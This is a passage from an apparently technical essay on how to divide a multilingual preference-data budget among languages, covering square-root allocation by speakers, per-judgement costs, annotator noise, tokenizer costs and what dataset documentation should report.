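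Accuracy within each language is a better argument for the square root than the analogy with voting, which some might use to defend it as a fair compromise. Maaser and Napel (2007), in *Equal Representation in Two-tier Voting Systems*, describe a rule that Penrose proposed in 1946 for councils in which a delegate votes on behalf of each constituency. If people vote independently, their influence is equal when each delegate's power is proportional to the square root of the constituency's population. The analogy is weak because a reward model learns from individual judgements, not from a single vote per language.

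A third view is that the sample should favour the people whom current models serve worst. Population is a poor guide to who they are, since Finnish has few speakers but plenty of text, while Hausa has 17 times as many speakers and far less data. Doubling the square-root weights of Hausa and Swahili would raise them to 1,445 and 1,452 prompts and cut every other language's share by about 14%, leaving Mandarin with 2,562. The factor of two is arbitrary, and measured rates of harmful or useless answers would be a better basis for the increase. Risk also varies within a language, because only some Hausa speakers read English well enough to switch to it.

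Evidence on transfer doesn't settle the dispute. *Budget-Xfer* (2026) divided a fixed budget among several source languages to train models for African languages. Using several sources was clearly better than using one, but equal and proportional division did not differ significantly. Some of the observed differences were as large as half a standard deviation, so the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect. It also measured how well the data served other languages rather than the people who supplied it.

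The developer can use different principles for different parts of the budget. Everyday prompts could follow the square-root rule, while safety prompts go mainly to languages in which tests show the model failing. Statistics can't resolve the harder disagreement about how much accuracy for Mandarin speakers is worth giving up to improve accuracy for Finnish or Hausa speakers.

### Cost, annotators and tokens

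Some languages cost more per judgement, partly because annotators' pay differs between countries. With a fixed amount of money, the efficient share of prompts for language $i$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{c_i}$, where $c_i$ is the cost of a judgement, so a language that costs four times as much per judgement should get half as many prompts. A higher cost is therefore a good reason to collect less in a language, but not to leave it out. Each language also adds fixed costs for recruiting, translating and checking, which are a stronger reason to avoid a sample of 50 languages than one of eight.

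Volunteers cost less than paid annotators, but they don't follow quotas. Termignon and colleagues report that the French government's website has had more than 300,000 visitors, but nearly all the prompts are in French or English. A developer could use such a site to find out what people ask, then pay annotators to fill the gaps.

Poor annotation is more damaging than a small share of the prompt budget. If annotators choose at random 20% of the time, the measured preference shrinks to 80% of its true size, and the developer needs $1/0.8^2$, or 1.56, times as many judgements to detect it. The 849 Swahili prompts would then provide only as much information as about 540 prompts judged without random choices. If the developer can find only a few reliable Swahili annotators, collecting fewer comparisons and checking them is better than filling the quota with careless ones.

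Tokenizers split text in some languages into many more tokens than in others, which makes models slower and more expensive to use. Ploeger and colleagues mention Finnish, with its long, complex words, as a challenge for tokenizers. The extra tokens add little to the cost of collecting preference data. Four answers totalling 3,000 tokens would cost three cents at an assumed $10 per million tokens, while five minutes of an annotator's time costs at least $2.33 at Community Alignment's rates, which start at $28 an hour. The extra tokens matter more later, when they raise the cost of training and everyday use. If a tokenizer handles a language so badly that the model can't write readable answers, the language should already have failed the pilot.

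### What to report

Poelman and colleagues found that none of the 103 papers claiming a typologically diverse selection explained whether that claim had influenced the number of languages they included. They ask authors to define what they mean by diversity and, preferably, to measure it. A preference dataset needs more detailed documentation than a benchmark because other developers may reweight it for different purposes. The right-hand column shows what the documentation for the example dataset would include.

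| Item | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| Universe and frame | All potential chatbot users; languages that passed the pilot, with those that failed and the reasons |
| Allocation | Square root of total speakers, with the source and year of each figure |
| Language and place | Eight languages; Spanish from Mexico and Spain; each annotator's country of residence |
| Concentration | Effective number of languages 5.6; effective number of families 5.6, with the version of the classification |
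| Prompts | Half shared and half local in each group, with who wrote or adapted them |
| Candidate responses | The model behind each answer, and whether its licence allows training |
| Judgements | Number per prompt and per annotator; pay; agreement and discarded rows for each language |
| Weights | Selection weight for every row; design effect of 1.27 from weighting alone |

Termignon and colleagues already publish some of this information. They date their language counts to 7 February 2026 and state that developers may use answers from proprietary models only for analysis and evaluation, not for training. They also say their privacy filter removes about 5% of conversations. Reporting that percentage for each language would show whether the filter removes a larger share of the Danish or Arabic data than of the French.
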